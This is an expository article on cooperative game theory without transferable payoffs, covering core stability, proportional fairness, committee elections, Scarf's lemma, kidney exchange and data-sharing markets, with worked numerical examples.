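Suppose two hospitals belong to a kidney exchange programme that gives hospital 1's patients 3 transplants and hospital 2's patients 5. The only exchange the two could run on their own would give hospital 1 8 transplants and hospital 2 4. If transplants could be transferred like money, the pair's worth would be 12, and its current 8 would be 4 short, or 2/3 of that worth. The hospitals could leave together, and hospital 1 could give 3 of its 8 transplants to hospital 2, making both better off. Because transplants can't be transferred, hospital 2 would lose one by leaving, so the pair stays.

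If every member of a coalition gains by leaving, the coalition's total rises too, so a coalition that would leave without transfers would also leave with them. The two tests can therefore disagree only when a coalition would leave with transfers but not without them.

Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2025), in *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs*, argue that the game without transferable payoffs suits programmes that several countries run together, because each country mostly cares how many of its own patients receive a kidney. They distinguish a weak core, where a coalition leaves only if every member gains, from a strong core, where it leaves if at least one member gains and none loses. These are unrelated to the weak and strong epsilon-cores. If members can transfer money, the two cores coincide, since a member who gains can give the others a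 little.

Approximate versions limit the incentive to leave in different ways. Write u_i for what player i has now and z_i for what i would get after leaving with coalition S. The coalition leaves only if, for every member,

- z_i > u_i + ε, a gain of more than a fixed amount. With free transfers this is the condition of the weak epsilon-core, which economists used for large markets.
- z_i > β·u_i, a gain by more than a factor β of at least 1. With free transfers this is the kappa-approximate core for κ = 1/β.
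- (|S|/n)·z_i ≥ u_i, with a strict inequality for at least one member. A coalition with a third of the players can claim only a third of what it would get by deciding alone.

### Public goods and claims in proportion to size

The condition with |S|/n comes from *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018). Residents who share a town library, for example, cannot take their part of it and leave. The condition therefore replaces the threat of leaving with a standard of fairness, under which a group should get at least its share of the population times what it would get if it decided everything.

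Their example uses four projects that residents of Durham, North Carolina, voted on in 2016: a school, a library, a college and a museum. Suppose the town can afford two of them. Of 100 voters, 51 want the school and the library and 49 want the college and the museum, and each voter values each project they want at 1. If the town builds the school and the library, the 49 get nothing and can claim 0.49 × 2 = 0.98 each. If it builds the school and the college, every voter gets 1, but the 51 can claim 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 each. For every choice, at least one group objects, so the core is empty.

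Reducing the claim by a factor does not always help. If two voters want different projects and the town can afford one, the loser has nothing and can claim a half, and no factor closes that gap. Fain and colleagues therefore add an amount α. An outcome is in their (δ, α)-core if no group S and alternative outcome satisfy

(|S|/n)·z_i ≥ (1 + δ)·u_i + α

for every member, with at least one strict inequality. They scale utilities so that each voter's favourite project is worth 1. An α of 2 therefore means the value of two favourite projects, whatever the currency. In the Durham example with δ = 0, the compromise of school and college needs an α of only 0.02, while the majority's choice needs 0.98.

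Fain and colleagues proved that an outcome with δ = 0 and α = 2 always exists when the town picks a fixed number of projects, or one option on each of several issues. This guarantees nothing in the Durham example, where nobody can get more than 2, but it matters when the town picks many projects. If the town picks 20 and half the voters agree on the same 20, they can claim 10 and must get at least 8. If the chosen projects must form a matching, Fain and colleagues proved that an outcome exists with α = 8 + 6/δ, which is 14 at δ = 1.

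Their method starts from a fact about projects that a town can fund in part. The plan that maximises the product of all voters' utilities is then in the core. A small step from this plan towards any alternative cannot raise the sum of the logarithms of the u_i, so

sum of z_i/u_i over all voters ≤ n.

If S objected, each member's ratio z_i/u_i would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher. The ratios in S would then add up to more than n, a contradiction. Whole projects cannot be adjusted in small steps, and a single voter with zero utility makes the product zero. Fain and colleagues add a constant to every utility before multiplying, which introduces an additive error.

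### Committee elections: from a factor of 32 to an exact core

A coalition's claim can also be limited by its budget, so that its members keep their full utility but can spend only their share of the money or seats. In a committee election with n voters and k seats, each voter approves some candidates, and any n/k voters can claim one seat. A committee is in the core if no coalition can use the seats it can claim to give every member more approved candidates than the committee does. In the Durham example, 50 voters can claim a project. The 51 could claim one, which is no more than the compromise gives them, and the 49 could claim none. Both the compromise and the majority's choice are therefore in this core.

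Whether such a committee always exists was an open question from 2017, and *Multi-Winner Voting Games in TU and NTU* (Chen and Hatschka, 2026) still described it as open in May 2026. Meanwhile, researchers had proved approximate versions, in which the number of members a coalition needs for its claim is multiplied by some factor. That factor fell from 32 in 2020, or 16 for approval votes, to 3.651 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) brought it to 1 in September 2026 by proving that the core is never empty. The proof has been checked by computer, and the paper also gives a fast algorithm for finding a committee in the core.

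Their proof gives each voter one unit of imaginary money to spend on approved winners, under these conditions:

- Each voter keeps back at least as much as they pay to any single winner.
- No winner receives more than the quota, n/k.
- The supporters of any losing candidate together keep back less than the quota.

A committee with such payments is in the core. Suppose a coalition S could claim enough seats for a set T of candidates that every member prefers. Each member is charged what they already pay for the winners in T, plus the amount they keep back for each new candidate in T they approve. Each member approves at least one more new candidate than winners dropped by T, and the amount they keep back is at least as large as any of their payments. So each member is charged at least their whole unit, and the total is at least |S|. But no candidate in T collects more than the quota, and the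 new ones collect less, so the total is below |T|·n/k. Therefore |S| is below |T|·n/k, and the coalition is too small to claim T.

If the town builds the school and the library, the 51 can pay 1/3 for each and keep 1/3, and the 49 keep everything. The college's supporters then hold 49, just under the quota of 50. Becker and colleagues note that their argument also works for any lower quota above n/(k + 1), which is 33⅓ here. At a quota of 34, the 49 could claim a project, and only compromises would be stable.

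To show that suitable payments exist for some committee, they choose the committee and payments together to maximise a score that rewards evenly spread payments. If a losing candidate's supporters held a full quota, swapping that candidate in would raise the score, so at the maximum no losing candidate's supporters hold a full quota.

Later that month Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, extended the method to projects with different costs and to voters who value each project anywhere from 0 to 1. For any coalition and any set of projects it can afford, some member would gain less than 1 from switching to that set. If all values are 0 or 1, a gain below 1 is no gain, so the outcome is again in the exact core. When voters can have any preferences over whole outcomes, the core can be empty, and *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026)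 obtains an approximation factor of 6.24.

### Scarf's lemma

The committee proof uses the structure of approval votes. A more general tool is a lemma that Herbert Scarf published in 1967. It takes a finite list of options, each of which involves certain players, and each player's ranking of the options that involve them. There are then non-negative weights on the options such that:

- for each player, the weights of their options add up to at most 1;
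- every option has a member whose weights add up to exactly 1 and who likes each of their weighted options at least as much as this one.

Suppose three players can work in pairs, and each player's payoff depends on the partner. Player 1 gets 2 with player 2 and 1 with player 3. Player 2 gets 2 with player 3 and 1 with player 1. Player 3 gets 2 with player 1 and 1 with player 2. No full-time pair is stable. If players 1 and 2 pair up, for example, player 2 prefers player 3, who has nothing and accepts. The lemma gives each pair a weight of 1/2, so each player works half-time with each of the other two and gets 1.5. If players 1 and 2 then left to work together full-time, player 2 would get only 1. Every pair has one member who would lose in this way, so no pair leaves.

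The solution is useful only if part-time arrangements are possible. A kidney swap cannot be done in part, and Csáji and colleagues give an example with seven patient–donor pairs per country in which even the weak core is empty. They also report that a simulation study with realistic data always found an exchange in the weak core. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) uses Scarf's lemma to find a fractional exchange, then rounds it to whole swaps with the help of donors who ask for no kidney in return. These donors serve the same purpose as a subsidy in games with money.

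### Data exchange without money

Data suit part-time arrangements better, because organisations can share part of a data set or trade repeatedly. *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing* (Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2024) studies hospitals or universities that want each other's data to improve their prediction models but do not sell data. A trusted clearinghouse trains the models and decides at random, with chosen probabilities, whose data each participant's model uses. On average, each participant must benefit others as much as it benefits.

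They prove that for every positive ε there is an exchange that no coalition can leave with a gain of more than ε for each member. The proof turns the infinitely many possible exchanges into a finite list:

1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For every group and every exchange it could run alone, round each member's payoff down to a multiple of ε/2, and list the resulting combinations of payoffs.
2. Let each participant rank the combinations by their own rounded payoff, and apply Scarf's lemma.
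3. Use the weights as probabilities, so that an exchange with weight 0.3 runs 30 percent of the time. Each exchange balances what its participants give and receive, so the mixture does too.
4. Take any exchange that a group might leave for. By the lemma, some member spends all their time in exchanges they rank at least as high, so on average they already get at least the rounded payoff of leaving. Rounding removed less than ε/2, so this member would gain less than ε.

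Scarf's weights are themselves the stable outcome here, because participants can carry them out as a timetable. In games with transferable payoffs, balanced weights instead test whether a stable division exists.

Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, add costs for sharing, such as lost privacy, and let participants share fractions of their data without a lottery. They prove that the exact core is never empty if benefits are concave, so that extra data help less and less, and costs are convex, so that extra sharing costs more and more. Averaging several exchanges then gives each participant at least the average of the payoffs from those exchanges. Without these conditions the core can be empty even with three participants. In one of their examples, sharing with two others costs too much, and data help only if almost the whole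 data set changes hands, so exchanging half of it is worthless.

### Finding a stable exchange

Scarf's lemma guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it. For ten participants and an ε of 0.1, the grid has 21 payoff levels per participant and about 17 trillion combinations. Song and colleagues proved that finding a core exchange is PPAD-hard even with concave benefits and convex costs, and even if only coalitions of limited size can leave. PPAD is a class of search problems, such as computing a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but no known fast method. Without the conditions on benefits and costs, deciding whether a core exchange exists is NP-hard. When the number of participants is not fixed, even checking whether a proposed exchange is in the core is intractable.

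In practice the search may be easier. Scarf's proof gives a step-by-step procedure for moving from one set of weights to the next. In simulations by Song and colleagues, the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of participants.

A simple rule is enough if only pairs can leave. Bhaskara and colleagues match the two participants who can give each other the largest equal benefit, set them aside, and repeat. No pair can then do better by leaving together, because whichever member was matched first already gets at least as much as the two could get together. Larger groups can sometimes do better by leaving. Suppose participant 1 has data that help only participant 2, participant 2 has data that help only participant 3, and participant 3 has data that help only participant 1. No two of them can trade, so the rule gives everyone nothing, although a three-way exchange would help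 them all.

Requiring stability can also greatly reduce the total benefit. In another example by Bhaskara and colleagues, n participants form a ring in which everyone can help one neighbour, for a benefit of 1 each. Two of them can do much better by trading with each other. With 1,002 participants, the ring would produce a total benefit of 1,002, but in any core exchange those two trade mostly with each other and the total is at most about 126. If the clearinghouse instead runs the exchange with the largest total benefit half the time and a core exchange the other half, then on average the total is at least half the maximum, and no coalition can more than double every member's payoff.

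### Competing firms and the beta-core

These models assume that an exchange between some participants does not hurt the rest. This assumption fails when firms compete for the same customers, since a rival with better predictions can take customers away. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, study firms whose payoffs are their market shares. A coalition that leaves must expect the response that is worst for it, in which all other firms share all their data with one another.

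If every customer picks the most accurate firm, and tied firms split the market, a core exchange always exists. Suppose there are three firms and a firm's accuracy is the amount of data it receives from others. Firms 1 and 2 share all their data with each other and get half the market each, and firm 3 gets nothing. Firm 1 would leave with firm 3 only if it got more than half the market. To get that, it would have to be more accurate than every other firm, so firm 3 would still get nothing.

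The core becomes empty if less accurate firms keep some customers. Suppose each firm's market share is proportional to its accuracy. Firm 3 can now give firm 1 all its data and ask for only a tenth of firm 1's data in return. Firm 2 has no partner left, so firm 1 gets 91 percent of the market and firm 3 gets 9 percent. By changing how much data it asks for, firm 3 can offer firm 1 any share from half the market upwards. Data then transfer payoffs between firms as money would, and the game becomes the pairs game, in which any two of three players can take everything.

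Tang and colleagues therefore use the beta-core, in which no coalition can raise every member's payoff by more than a factor β. They calculate the smallest β that always allows such an exchange, when a firm's market share is proportional to an increasing function g of its accuracy and g(0) = 0. If all n firms share everything, each has 1/n of the market. If k of them leave, each of these receives data from k − 1 others, and each remaining firm from n − k − 1 others. The payoff of a firm that leaves changes by the factor

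n·g(k − 1) / (k·g(k − 1) + (n − k)·g(n − k − 1)),

where the last term is 0 if k = n. The smallest sufficient β is the largest value of this expression over all k. No other exchange does better, because unequal payoffs leave some large group of firms with less to lose.

For three firms β is 3/2, since two firms that leave together go from 1/3 of the market each to 1/2 each. This is the reciprocal of the kappa* of 2/3 in the pairs game. In a very large market β approaches 1.207 if market share is proportional to accuracy, and 4/3 if it is proportional to accuracy squared. In the squared case the worst threat comes from two thirds of the firms leaving together. Each of them increases its share by a third, and the excluded firms' combined share falls from 33 to 11 percent.

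Measuring gains as ratios gives odd results for firms with no customers. When firms 1 and 2 share data and firm 3 has nothing, any gain for firm 3 is an infinite ratio, so only firm 1's gain counts. Firm 3 can nearly double firm 1's market share while asking for almost no data, so this exchange needs a β of 2. With a fourth firm that also has nothing, firms 3 and 4 could share their data and each go from 0 to a quarter of the market. Both ratios are infinite, so no β makes the original exchange approximately stable. A limit on the gain in market share would still work, because an ε of 1/4 rules out this departure. Tang and colleagues point out that the infinite ratios do not affect their result, because full sharing leaves every firm with customers.

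They also show that an exact core exists if every group that shares data must split its combined market share equally. The procedure for finding it fixes the group that would give its members the most, then repeats with the remaining firms. In any coalition that might leave, a member whose group formed earliest cannot gain. In the three-firm market, firms 1 and 2 again take half each. Firm 3 can no longer win over firm 1 by asking for less data, because a new pair would also have to split equally, and firm 1 already has half.
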